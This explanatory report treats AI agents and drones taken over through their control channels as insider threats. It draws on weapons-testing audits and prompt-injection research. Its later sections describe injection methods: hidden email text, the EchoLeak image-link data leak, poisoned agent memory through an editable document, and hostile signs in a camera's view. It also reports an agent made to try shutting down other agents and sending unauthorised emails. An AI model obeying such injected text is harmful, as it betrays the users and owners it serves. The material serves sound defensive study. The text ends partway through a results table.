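# Autonomous systems as insider threats once their control channel is compromised

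## How a hijacked autonomous system becomes an insider

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task by choosing its own next steps, without a person approving each one. Examples include survey drones, the controllers that open and close valves in a chemical plant, and the AI agents that now do a good deal of office work. To be useful, such a system needs the means to act, such as passwords, software tools, motors and, in some cases, weapons. It also needs a source of instructions. Whoever takes control of that source can use the system's passwords, tools and equipment from inside the defences that the owner built to keep strangers out.

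Security specialists call an employee or contractor who uses their pass and password against the organisation an insider threat. A hijacked machine is similar enough that some safeguards against human insiders still work, but those that depend on the insider being a person do not.

A system's *control channel* is any path by which it receives what it treats as commands or trusted data. This includes the operator's console and the radio link to a drone. It also includes navigation satellite signals, because a drone that accepts a false position will fly to the wrong place just as if someone had ordered it there. For an AI agent, the channel includes all the text it reads. Owners tend to undercount these paths. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency, several weapons officials were reassured that their systems had no direct internet connection,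 but the auditors pointed to radio and radar receivers as ways in. The Defense Department's test office regards any exchange of information as a potential access point.

*Authority* means everything the system is technically able to do with its credentials, tools and actuators (the motors, valves and other parts that move things), even if its owner never intended it. An agent that should only file invoices but holds a password to the whole finance system has authority over the whole finance system. A *takeover*, or hijack, happens when an outsider becomes able to direct a system through its control channel while the system keeps its legitimate authority. The outsider can then use the system's credentials without having to steal them.

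This section uses two invented but ordinary systems as examples. The first is an AI agent in a company's accounts office. A person gives it a task in everyday language, and an AI model completes the task by calling software tools in a loop, as described in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025). Its tools let it read and send the office's mail, open the office's shared files and make payments. The second is an inspection drone at a chemical works. It flies at 20 metres per second, films pipes and tanks, navigates by satellite and takes orders from an operator over a radio link.

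A stranger might hijack the agent by sending an email containing instructions, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. This is called prompt injection. The stranger might hijack the drone by seizing its radio link or broadcasting false satellite signals. None of these attacks requires an account on the company's computers or a pass to its gate.

### Insiders, near-siders and remote users

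The US Defense Department classifies possible attackers by the access they start with. In the definitions that GAO reproduces, an insider has authorisation to use a system, such as a username and password, and physical access to all or part of it. A near-sider, such as someone touring a Navy ship, has physical access but no authorisation. A remote user has neither authorisation nor physical access.

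A defence can be good against one of these and poor against another. Testers found that one weapon system kept out remote users satisfactorily but failed against insiders and near-siders. It therefore matters which category a hijacked system falls into. The hijacker is usually a remote user and may remain one throughout, but the company's inner defences face only the agent, which logs in with valid credentials from its usual machine, or the drone, which is already in the air above the tanks. By the department's two criteria, authorisation and physical access, both are insiders. A barrier against remote users may prevent the takeover, but it can do very little about what the system does afterwards.

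Stolen human credentials produce a similar effect. In the 2014 attack on the Office of Personnel Management, which holds the US government's personnel records, the attackers logged in with a contractor's credentials and stayed in the networks for at least 14 months, according to GAO. They took the files of 4.2 million employees and background information on 21 million people. Those attackers had to do the work themselves, whereas someone who hijacks an autonomous system gains its credentials and can also use the system to do the work.

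Official definitions do not yet fully cover hijacked machines. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as "any person" who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Read strictly, that excludes machines. Yet the same page includes harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", and a hijacked drone could fairly be called unwitting. In September 2026, CISA revised its main guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers its use to deceive employees but not the risk from an organisation's own AI systems. Rex Booth, security chief at SailPoint, argued in response that the category of insider now includes machine accounts and AI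 agents. Booth has a commercial interest in that view, since SailPoint sells software for managing such accounts, but he is right by the Defense Department's criteria.

### The confused deputy

A system that works as designed can still end up serving a stranger. The standard account is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write in the company's own directory so that it could record statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. One day a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes. The customer presumably had no permission to write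 to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with its notes.

Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct when it was written, and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler an unrelated licence. The obvious patches did not work either. Forbidding output to the company's directory would block legitimate requests, and forbidding output to the billing file by name would leave every other sensitive file exposed. Hardy thought the trouble was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the company and some from the customer, and could not specify which it was using at a given moment.

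The office agent is in the same position, because its authority to pay comes from the company while some of the text that steers it comes from whoever sends an email. If the agent can only summarise mail, a stranger who hijacks it can do limited harm. If it also has access to the payment system, the same weakness lets the stranger steal money, even though the agent's software hasn't changed.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A customer would hand the compiler a token for their own output file, and could not hand over a token for the bills unless they had one. This works if the program uses each token only for its intended purpose, as the compiler could, because its code handled notes and statistics separately. An AI agent has more difficulty because it takes in its employer's instructions and a stranger's email as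 one stream of text. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that nothing in that stream provides an unforgeable mark of who wrote which part.

Some takeovers do not involve this kind of confusion. An attacker who seizes the drone's radio link replaces the operator, and the drone then follows only the attacker's commands. False satellite signals are closer to Hardy's case, because the drone continues to follow its owner's route but flies it in the wrong place. The difference would matter to an investigator afterwards, but it matters less to someone trying to limit the damage, since the drone has the same motors and momentum either way.

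### A hijacked machine compared with a disloyal employee

Many of the measures organisations take against human insiders focus on character and motive. CISA describes people who act for personal gain, or who want to "get even" over a missed promotion, a bonus or a dismissal. The safeguards reflect this view of insiders. The agency's *Insider Threat Mitigation Resources and Tools* include a fact sheet on employment screening. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its revised guide is meant to help employees recognise behaviour that may signal a risk. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that does research for the US government, offers to reduce insider risk by "influencing attitudes, intentions, decisions, and behaviors".

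A drone has no grievance to notice and no career to lose, so the threat of punishment can deter only the person behind the hijack, and only if someone can identify that person. Vetting is not much more useful. A person's clean record is some evidence of how they will behave next year, but a single email can redirect an AI agent that passed every test that morning. Interviewing an AI agent is possible but unreliable, because the answers come from the same model that is following the attacker's text, which may include instructions for answering such questions.

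A hijacked system can also do damage quickly. Suppose a guard at the chemical works needs 30 seconds to notice that the drone has left its route and another 30 to get someone to act. At 20 metres per second, the drone will have flown 1.2 kilometres by then. If the office agent can complete a payment every five seconds, it can make 120 of them while a member of staff is away from their desk for ten minutes. The important measure for security is *reachable harm*, the most damage a hijacked system could do with its authority before someone or something stops it. A disloyal clerk might eventually do as much damage, but over weeks, with breaks in which to reconsider.

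The risk grows when a company runs many copies of the same agent. If fifty instances share a model and instructions, an email that hijacks one has a good chance of hijacking the rest, whereas fifty clerks would not all turn disloyal after reading the same message. This weakens one of the best human safeguards, the rule that a second person must approve a large payment. If the second approver is another copy of the agent reading the same invoice, its approval adds little protection.

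A machine insider is in some ways easier to defend against than a human one. Its owner can narrow its permissions without causing offence and withdraw its access without notice or a disciplinary hearing. Safeguards that limit access, rather than judge character, work well for both. Morey Haber of the security firm BeyondTrust, quoted by SecureWorld, recommends the same ones for AI agents as for staff, including *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the authority its present task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. Recognising the bad insider remains as hard as ever. Mika Aalto of Hoxhunt, another security firm, compares it to looking for "needles in boxes of needles", because everyone under observation is an authorised user doing a real job.

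A hijacked system pursues an outsider's aims, but an AI could also pursue hostile aims of its own without a compromised channel. Containment measures must meet much the same requirements in both cases, because a limit that depends on the system's cooperation will fail once the system is hostile, whatever the cause.

### The reference monitor and three questions for any safeguard

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report for the US Air Force, treated the insider problem as one of access rather than character. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. Until then, defence had mostly meant a barrier around the machine and a group of users with the same clearance. The report pointed out that a malicious user with legitimate access is already past the barrier, so the defence has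 to be where the computer controls what each program may do.

The panel proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of permissions and allows or refuses it. The list can be drawn as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions in the cells. The office agent's row might give it "read" and "send" for the mailbox, "read" for the shared files and "pay existing suppliers" for the payment system.

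Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof. The system must invoke it every time, with no exempt programs. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works.

Few systems of the day came close. Anderson's example was the Honeywell 635 computer, which ran the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reasonable but limited monitor. However, programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always happen. The operating system itself could not count as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

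Bhattarai and Vu of Los Alamos National Laboratory apply the same idea to AI agents by treating the language model as untrusted. The model may propose an action from a fixed vocabulary. A conventional program outside the model then allows or denies the action by fixed rules, and other trusted code carries it out if it is allowed. A persuasive email can still change what the model proposes, but it can't change the rules.

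Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a second AI model does the checking and correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can still exploit the other 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Conventional monitors are hard to place when the system being monitored is an agent. If the agent works a screen by clicks and keystrokes, a monitor that sees only those can hardly tell a payment from a search, so it has to sit at a level where it can recognise a payment.

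Anderson acknowledged that even a perfect reference monitor depends on the computer having correctly identified every user and on secure communications between users and the computer. A takeover breaks those assumptions. When the office agent asks to pay an existing supplier, the monitor finds the permission in the grid and allows the payment, even though a stranger originated the request. Anderson saw the same danger in networks, where computers accepted one another's messages as valid on what the study called a "questionable basis". A malicious user who controlled one computer might compromise the whole network.

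The requirements and the assumptions together yield three questions to ask of any safeguard on a system that an attacker may come to control:

1. Does it need the cooperation of the hijacked system?
2. Does it need the channel that the attacker holds?
3. Does it need data that the attacker can forge?

The question about cooperation comes from the demand for a tamper-proof mechanism that always runs. If the hijacked system can alter a control or choose when to consult it, so can the attacker. An instruction telling the office agent to ask before paying a new supplier therefore doesn't meet this demand. The question about the channel comes from Anderson's assumption of secure communications, because an order to land is useless if it must travel over the radio link the attacker has seized. The question about data extends the assumption that the computer can correctly identify who is making a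 request. A drone's computer also needs the drone's correct position. An alarm that sounds when the drone's reported position leaves the site will not sound if the attacker supplies a false position inside the site.

Anderson's requirement that a control be small adds no separate question, but it affects how far to believe the answers, because nobody can say with confidence what a control depends on if it is too large to examine.

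A safeguard is an *independent control* if the answer to all three questions is no. One example is a daily ceiling on payments that the company's bank enforces and the agent cannot raise. That condition needs checking. If the bank will lift the ceiling when the accounts office emails to ask, the control depends on the mailbox that the agent reads and writes, so it is not independent.

A safeguard that fails one of the three questions can still be useful. A model that ignores most hidden instructions will be taken over less often than one that obeys them all, but the owner should not rely on that resistance once a takeover has happened. Passing all three questions also doesn't show that a safeguard is strong. Bhattarai and Vu separate authorisation, which their monitor can enforce, from safety in general, since an agent with permission to send email can send harmful email. Similarly, a bank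 limit of a million euros a day may be entirely independent of the agent, but it will not stop a company with half a million in its account from losing all of it.

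## Establish how the system can be taken over: lessons from weapons audits

Before owners can tell whether a safeguard depends on the attacker's channel, they need to know which channels an attacker could take. This requires listing every path by which commands or trusted data reach the system and having a test team try to take it over through each one. US weapons programmes have been doing this for years, some reluctantly, and the government has published enough about the results to be a useful guide for owners of drones, plant controllers and AI agents.

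### List every path into the system

It helps to begin with what data the system receives, because an owner who begins with its connections may stop at "it isn't on the internet", as some weapons officials did. Experts and test officials told GAO that programmes had generally not understood the many ways information flowed in and out of their weapons. Even a system with no network connection can take in data from a USB stick or a compact disc. Defense Department officials also said that a programme office might not know which industrial control systems its weapon contained. These computers operate equipment such as valves and pumps, and on a ship they may run the engines and fire suppression.

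For the inspection drone at the chemical works, a first version of the list might look like this:

| Path | What the drone takes from it | Who might reach it | What a tester would try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's radio link | Orders to move, film or land | Anyone within radio range | Sending orders from a second transmitter |
| Satellite navigation receiver | Position and time | Anyone within range who has a transmitter | Supplying a false position, inside a shielded room |
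| Operator's console | Routes and flight limits | Staff, and anyone who breaks into the console's computer | Changing a route from an ordinary staff account |
| Maintenance port | Settings and new software | Technicians, and visitors to the hangar | Plugging in a laptop without a password |
| Manufacturer's update service | New software | The manufacturer's staff and suppliers | Offering the drone an altered update |
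| Charging dock on the works network | Maps and schedules | Anyone using an office computer | Reaching the drone from the accounts office |

The last three rows are the easiest to miss, because few people think of a charging dock as a way to fly a drone.

The owner then has to follow each path back to the first point an outsider could reach. GAO gives two civilian cases in which that point was well outside the system under attack. In 2013, attackers stole data on 41 million customers of the retailer Target. Its payment system had no direct internet connection, but it shared a network with another system, and the attackers entered that network through a subcontractor for refrigeration, heating and air conditioning. In 2015, researchers remotely shut off a Jeep Cherokee's engine and controlled its brakes. They got in through an internet-connected component and moved from there to the internal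 wiring that links the car's control units.

Weapons have long chains of this kind too. They rely on outside systems for navigation and orders, and some connect to equipment, such as an electrical system, that may be on the public internet. Officials from one heavily connected programme told GAO that their weapon was only as secure as its weakest link, but secrecy rules kept them from learning the weaknesses of the systems it connected to. A company may have similar trouble with a supplier that won't discuss its flaws, but it can at least record the supplier's connection as a path it has not shown to be safe.

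Physical access belongs on the list as well. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sponsors teams that try to get into secure buildings and then see what that access lets them do to the computers. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records nine of these missions in the year to September 2025. The teams found weaknesses at several facilities that allowed a later attack on the networks. An attacker could get into the drone in a similar way, through a maintenance port in an unlocked hangar.

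### Have a test team try to take control

An owner can list what they think the system will accept, but it takes an attack to find out whether the list is right. GAO's 2018 audit is the best-known public account of such attacks. The auditors read reports of cyber tests that military teams had carried out between 2012 and 2017, and did not attack any weapons themselves. They chose reports covering at least one programme from each service and several types of weapon. They also interviewed the military test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine programme offices, hand-picked to cover every service and to include weapons with many connections.

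Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had weaknesses that could make a mission fail. Test teams quickly took full or partial control of weapons with fairly simple tools. In one case, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Several systems contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet.

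Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official objected that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined attacker can spend months or years on an attack and won't care whether a password takes hours or days to break. That objection seems right. The quick guess is evidence of a bad password, but we can infer little from it about how the rest of the system would hold up.

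One team took over the operators' terminals, saw in real time what the operators saw, and could manipulate the system while observing how they reacted. Another put a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Those weapons had people at the screens, but a drone on an automatic inspection flight may have nobody watching closely enough to notice even an intruder who makes no effort to hide.

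The most instructive failure was in a weapon whose role-based access control appeared correct but could be bypassed. This control limits each user to the information and functions their job requires. Because the weapon's internal communications were unencrypted, an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in transit and log in as the administrator.

A hijacked system could do the same with any password it can read. Suppose the office agent's permissions cover only mail, shared files and payments to existing suppliers, but someone has saved the bank's administrator password in a shared folder. The agent then has the administrator's authority too, although its listed permissions don't show it. Testers should therefore report whether they got in through each path and how far they could get from there.

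Programmes also left some known flaws unrepaired. In one test, the team took control of the system using weaknesses from an earlier assessment. The programme had corrected 1 of the 20 weaknesses that assessment identified. Officials said they had found a solution but for some reason it had not been implemented, and they blamed contractor error. A different team used 10 weaknesses that earlier testers had reported.

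There can be good reasons to delay a fix. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days of release, but fully testing a fix could take months, and a faulty one might bring down an aircraft. The owner of a chemical plant faces the same choice with its valve controllers. The weakness stays open during the delay, so the inventory should list it against the path it affects and name whoever has to close it. It should come off the list only after testers have tried the same attack again and failed.

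Testing can itself be dangerous. Even scanning a weapon, which means sending it messages to see which parts respond, shut down parts of some systems, and one team had to stop for safety reasons after a scan. The drone's first test should be on the ground with the propellers off.

### Test the people who are supposed to notice

The test reports also describe operators failing to notice intruders after the break-in. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected. Another was deliberately "noisy", making no attempt to hide, and the operators still missed it. In several tests, the system's logs had recorded the intruders' activity but nobody had read them, and one system had no written procedure for reviewing its logs.

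In other tests, operators missed attacks because the signs looked routine. One intrusion detection system correctly identified the testers, but operators ignored it because it was always "red". Another test team briefly disabled a weapon system by rebooting it, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. Attacks on an autonomous system that often loses its link or wanders slightly off course could go unnoticed for the same reason.

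When operators failed to detect an attack, the testers told them about it so that the test could still measure their response. This practice is worth copying, because otherwise poor detection would hide a poor response. In one case, operators spotted the intrusion and tried to block it, but the test team easily got around their measures. In another, operators needed outside help to restore the weapon. A plant manager who runs such a test should find out how long the guard takes to notice the drone's behaviour and whether the guard's response changes it.

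### How much access should the testers have?

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never undergone a cyber assessment. Officials from one defence agency could not point to any test results and instead listed the controls they had installed. The weapon that exposed its administrator's password could have passed an inspection based on such a list, because it did have role-based access control installed.

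Some officials disputed the results of tests on their systems. Officials from one programme complained that the testers had more information and access than a real adversary would. Officials from another objected that the testers had asked for design details, and so relied on the programme office to point out its own weak spots. Test organisations and the NSA rejected these complaints. They said that real attackers don't face the testers' deadlines and tight budgets, and that the extra help lets a short test come closer to simulating a moderate or advanced attacker.

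The officials' objection is reasonable if the test is meant to estimate how likely a takeover is, because a tester who starts with a password has not shown that a stranger could obtain one. The objection is much weaker if the test is meant to show what a takeover would lead to. Someone who hijacks an autonomous system starts with all the access that system has, so giving the testers less would be unrealistic.

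An owner needs both kinds of test. For the office agent, one team would start with only its public email address. Another would log in with the agent's account and see how much money they could move before somebody stopped them. This second test would measure how much harm an intruder could do through the account, and its result would be useful even if the first team failed to get in.

Red teams, the testers who play the attacker, can fail even when they start with access to a network. DOT&E's fiscal 2022 *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers 49 assessments, reports that at least two military commands had strengthened their headquarters networks considerably. Red teams were given access to those networks and still could not penetrate or move around them.

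Those two commands seem to have been unusual. A year later, the fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* found that most of the commands and services it assessed had effective outer defences, but often lacked defences against someone already inside, where red teams generally succeeded. Most of these assessments covered networks and exercises rather than single weapons, but they support the case for testing from the inside. An organisation that tested only its perimeter in 2023 could have done well on the test while having very little protection against a hijacked machine.

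### Record what the tests left out

GAO kept the names of the systems secret and was deliberately vague about some details. A reader cannot tell whether the system that the pair broke into in an hour was an aircraft or a radio, since GAO counts both as weapon systems. Each example comes from one system and may not apply to others. The weapons were also still in development, and their makers may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service, so the audit does not describe the arsenal today.

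Other limits suggest that the testers missed a good deal. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. With so little time, testers look for the easiest way in and leave the rest unexplored. They mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and they generally did not target industrial control systems or devices not connected to the internet. The tests also did not cover counterfeit parts.

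These omissions are a problem for the owner of an autonomous system. The valve controllers in a chemical plant are industrial control systems, and the drone's most exposed connection is a radio link that may not use the internet. If the testers did not try a path, the inventory should mark it as unknown, because readers could easily mistake a blank for a pass.

Longer tests fill some of the gaps. Between exercises, DOT&E now funds persistent cyber operations, in which a red team stays on a network well beyond the usual week or two. The extra time lets the team do quieter reconnaissance and find weaknesses that a short visit would miss. DOT&E lists six such campaigns in fiscal 2025.

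More time does not help testers who lack permission to examine a system. In at least one case GAO reviewed, a weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the test team was not allowed to attack. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E similarly complained that contracts with commercial cloud companies prevented the department from independently assessing the companies' equipment, even though critical missions were moving onto it. By the following year, the department's main cloud contracts and recent legislation required such assessments, but DOT&E reported that limited access was still preventing them.

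A buyer has the most leverage before signing a contract. According to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*, GAO's follow-up audit in March 2021 found that cybersecurity requirements were missing or unclear in the contracts of the programmes it reviewed. The chemical works should use its contract to require the drone's manufacturer to let testers attack the update service and to fix the flaws they find. Otherwise that row of the table may stay blank for as long as the drone is in use.

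### What newer tests found

DOT&E's latest figures appear better. In fiscal 2025, the office judged the survivability of 12 systems, meaning their ability to keep doing their essential work under attack. It found 6 survivable, 2 partly survivable and 4 not survivable. Over the previous nine years, it found only 40 of 132 survivable, or 30%.

The increase from 30% to half could be due to luck, because only 12 systems were assessed. If each system still had a 30% chance of passing, at least six of the 12 would pass about one time in eight. The mix of systems also changes from year to year. The figure doesn't measure cyber security alone, since survivability includes resistance to missiles, jamming and chemical weapons, but DOT&E attributes the six failures and partial failures mainly to cyber weaknesses.

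The same report gives other evidence of improvement. Red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access to military networks. In joint exercises, attackers and defenders share what they find, and the owners repair some flaws almost immediately, which is a clear advance on the programme that had fixed 1 flaw in 20. However, the office adds that red teams need more resources, so their own limits may explain some of their difficulty.

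In fiscal 2022, DOT&E warned that "relatively simple" radio attacks had caused major disruption in exercises and a small number of operational tests. In these attacks, the attacker hides harmful data in a transmission that the target's receiver is built to accept. The office also warned of direct attacks on the data buses that carry messages between the parts of an aircraft, ship or vehicle. It thought the department's defensive plans focused too much on internet-style networks to deal with either kind of attack. Simple radio attacks disrupted critical missions again in fiscal 2023.

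DOT&E was writing about disrupted missions, and its public account does not describe anyone steering an aircraft this way. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that attackers can get in through radio receivers than that they can take complete control through them. Receivers should still be among a drone owner's main concerns, because a drone depends on them throughout the flight and an attacker can reach them without touching any computer on the site.

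The office has also worked out how to test such attacks without endangering crews. It collected two years of data on attacks against the transponders that identify aircraft, then built tools to reproduce the effects in aircraft flying during exercises. Work on transponders continued in fiscal 2025 and extended to military and civilian data links. Before using any real interference, the drone's owner can similarly make the flight software behave as if the receiver had accepted a false position, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

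### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E, the office that produces these findings, to cut its workforce and any functions the law did not require. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The Cyber Assessment Program fell from 10 posts to 5 and then recovered to 9, a proportionally smaller net cut than in the rest of the office.

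The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight also dropped, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, as the office merged some entries and removed others. The removed programmes may still be tested, because the military services conduct many of the tests themselves, but they lose an independent check on whether those tests are good enough.

Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. DOT&E's own report contains a small example. In August 2025 a military test organisation carried out a cyber assessment of the department's office software, and DOT&E had nobody available to observe it. Future survivability figures will need more careful reading, because a system with no reported weaknesses may have some that nobody had time to find.

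There is less public evidence about unmanned weapons in particular. GAO completed a classified report on the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems in March 2025. Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Navy Improve Drone Development Via Reorganization, Iterative Approach* describes recommendations on how the Navy organises and develops these systems, which the Navy had not fully carried out more than a year later. These recommendations give little indication of how easily a stranger could take control of an unmanned boat.

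Testers are still working out how to properly attack weapons that use AI. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E was preparing for AI assessments. Three years later it had begun some assessments and reported to the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, but it was still holding working groups on the methods and tools its red teams would need. An owner who buys an AI-enabled system cannot assume that a standard penetration test covers the model. The test may show that outsiders cannot log in, but not how the model will respond to a message they send it.

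## Establish what an AI agent will accept as a command

An AI agent accepts commands in ordinary language, and the language model that chooses its next step receives them through the same input as the other text it reads. A valve controller, by contrast, accepts commands in a fixed format at known inputs.

### One stream of text

Before each step, the software around the model combines the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request and whatever the agent's tools have fetched, such as the morning's emails, into one long text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to rank the company's and the user's words above anything that arrives through a tool. However, this training produces only a strong tendency. The model works out its next step from the whole text, so any part can affect the result. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026)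 traces prompt injection to this lack of a reliable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the contents of the form separately. The office agent has no equally clean fix, because its job is to act on what emails ask for. A supplier who writes "please pay the attached invoice by Friday" is making a legitimate request, and an agent that ignored all emailed requests would be useless. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Brodt and colleagues quote, warns against equating the two attacks and calls prompt injection "dangerously misunderstood".

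A harmless example shows how a takeover happens. The clerk asks the office agent to summarise the morning's mail. The agent calls its mail tool, which returns ten messages. One is an advertisement from a stranger selling office plants, who has included a request for any software that reads it to email the clerk the word "fern". The surrounding software adds all ten messages to the model's input and runs the model again. The model may treat the request as part of the advertisement and mention it in the summary. Or it may call the tool for sending mail and email "fern" to the clerk, in which case the stranger has directed the agent.

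A reference monitor would not have stopped the message, because the agent is allowed to send mail. An owner can safely try the "fern" version on a real agent.

The clerk might not see the sentence even after opening the email. Attackers can write text in the background colour, or use characters that the model processes but the mail program does not display. They can also put instructions in images and sound recordings. The office agent's control channel is therefore open to anyone who can email the office, edit a shared file or publish a web page that the agent might open.

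### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a widely used product is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attacker who could not put questions to Copilot and had no other access inside the company. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, those instructions led Copilot to include an image in its reply, with the sensitive information in the image's web address. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

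The attack got past three of Microsoft's defences: a program that looked for injected instructions, another that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and browser settings that limited which sites the page could load content from.

The attack needed only read access because the browser sent the data. An agent that can read confidential files but not send them can therefore still leak them, so the inventory of paths should also cover what other software does with the agent's output.

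### Hostile instructions that stay in memory

An injected instruction often stops working when a session ends, because the next session starts without the earlier text. But agents that keep notes between sessions can carry the instruction over. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone other than an agent's owner could keep control of it this way. The outsider persuaded the agent to help write a "constitution", stored as a web document that the outsider could edit. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory file.

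After that, the outsider could give the agent new instructions by editing the document. One edit introduced an "Agents' Security Test Day", on which the agent was to make other agents shut down, and it tried to. The agent also removed people from a chat server, sent unauthorised emails and shared the document with other agents. The link in its memory file stayed the same while the text behind it changed, so checking the file would not have revealed the edits. This is a single case study, so it doesn't measure how often agents would fall for the trick, but it shows that checking a memory only when the agent saves it is not enough.

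Brodt and colleagues use the word *promptware* for text, images or sound that make a language model behave as if it were running malicious software. They describe two ways it can persist. Hostile text may sit in an email archive or shared document, where it takes effect only if the agent retrieves it. Or it may enter the long-term memory that the software adds to every conversation, and so affect all of them. In an October 2024 demonstration, instructions in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly fetch new commands from a web page, which let the attacker control it remotely.

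Brodt and colleagues date a more recent attack on ChatGPT, ZombieAgent, to January 2026. It arrived in an email or file, stored itself in long-term memory, copied itself to spread further and extracted data. Their list of 36 cases includes both researchers' demonstrations and real incidents, so ZombieAgent's inclusion shows that the attack worked against ChatGPT but not that criminals used it.

The paper divides such attacks into seven stages, from first access to final harm. Its table of cases supports the abstract's count of at least 21 that reached four or more stages, rather than the 15 given in the introduction. The listed attacks reached two or three stages in 2023 and routinely reached four or more by 2025. If the office agent's memory has been poisoned, deleting the stranger's email may not end the takeover, so recovery includes cleaning the memory.

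### Signs and notices as commands to robots

The inventory for the inspection drone had six paths. If the manufacturer adds an AI model that interprets the camera's images, the drone's owner has to add the camera as a seventh path, because anyone who can put up a sign near the tanks can then try to command the drone.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) built attacks of this kind. They used a computer search to find wordings that influenced the model, then put them on signs in the camera's view. The signs misled AI models that were choosing a drone's emergency landing site, following an object from the air or driving a car. The researchers also tried the attack on a real robotic vehicle, so the evidence is not limited to simulation.

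*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studies teams of robots that might read a notice on a counter or a label on an appliance. The robot software could not read text from camera images, so the researchers typed the hostile words directly into its list of observations. The study therefore tests whether the model obeys the words, but not whether a camera could read them from a crumpled notice in poor light.

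Words can also reach a robot through its microphone, its memory, a web search or another robot, according to *AuthGuard-R* (2026). The same paper mentions attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot stopped or distracted. If a designer makes the drone land whenever it reads "danger", strangers can easily ground it.

Some visual attacks contain no words, so filtering text would not stop them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI-controlled robots, describes an umbrella whose pattern makes a tracking drone fly too close to the person holding it.

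### How often the attacks succeed

Researchers now have good measurements of how often attackers can take over AI agents, but readers need to know who attacked, how many times they tried and what counted as success to make sense of the percentages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize pool. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held six rounds of the competition by August 2026.

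The firm keeps successful attacks and replays them against newer models. Results appear in the test reports published with two models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic also publishes results against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a group of AI agents work together to find attacks.

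| Test | Attacker | Attempts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | 464 people competing for prizes | About 272,000 in total | A harmful action, in most scenarios with no sign of it in the agent's final reply | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1, saved attacks | 1,804 attacks from earlier competitions | Up to 15 per scenario | A harmful action, such as leaking data or making a payment | 1.0% chance of at least one success |
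| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, saved attacks | 1,810 attacks from earlier competitions | Up to 15 per scenario | The same kinds of harmful action | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1, coding | A stronger version of Shade, trained on the test scenarios | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | The agent follows the injected instruction | 12.8% of attempts, and at least once in 36 scenarios |
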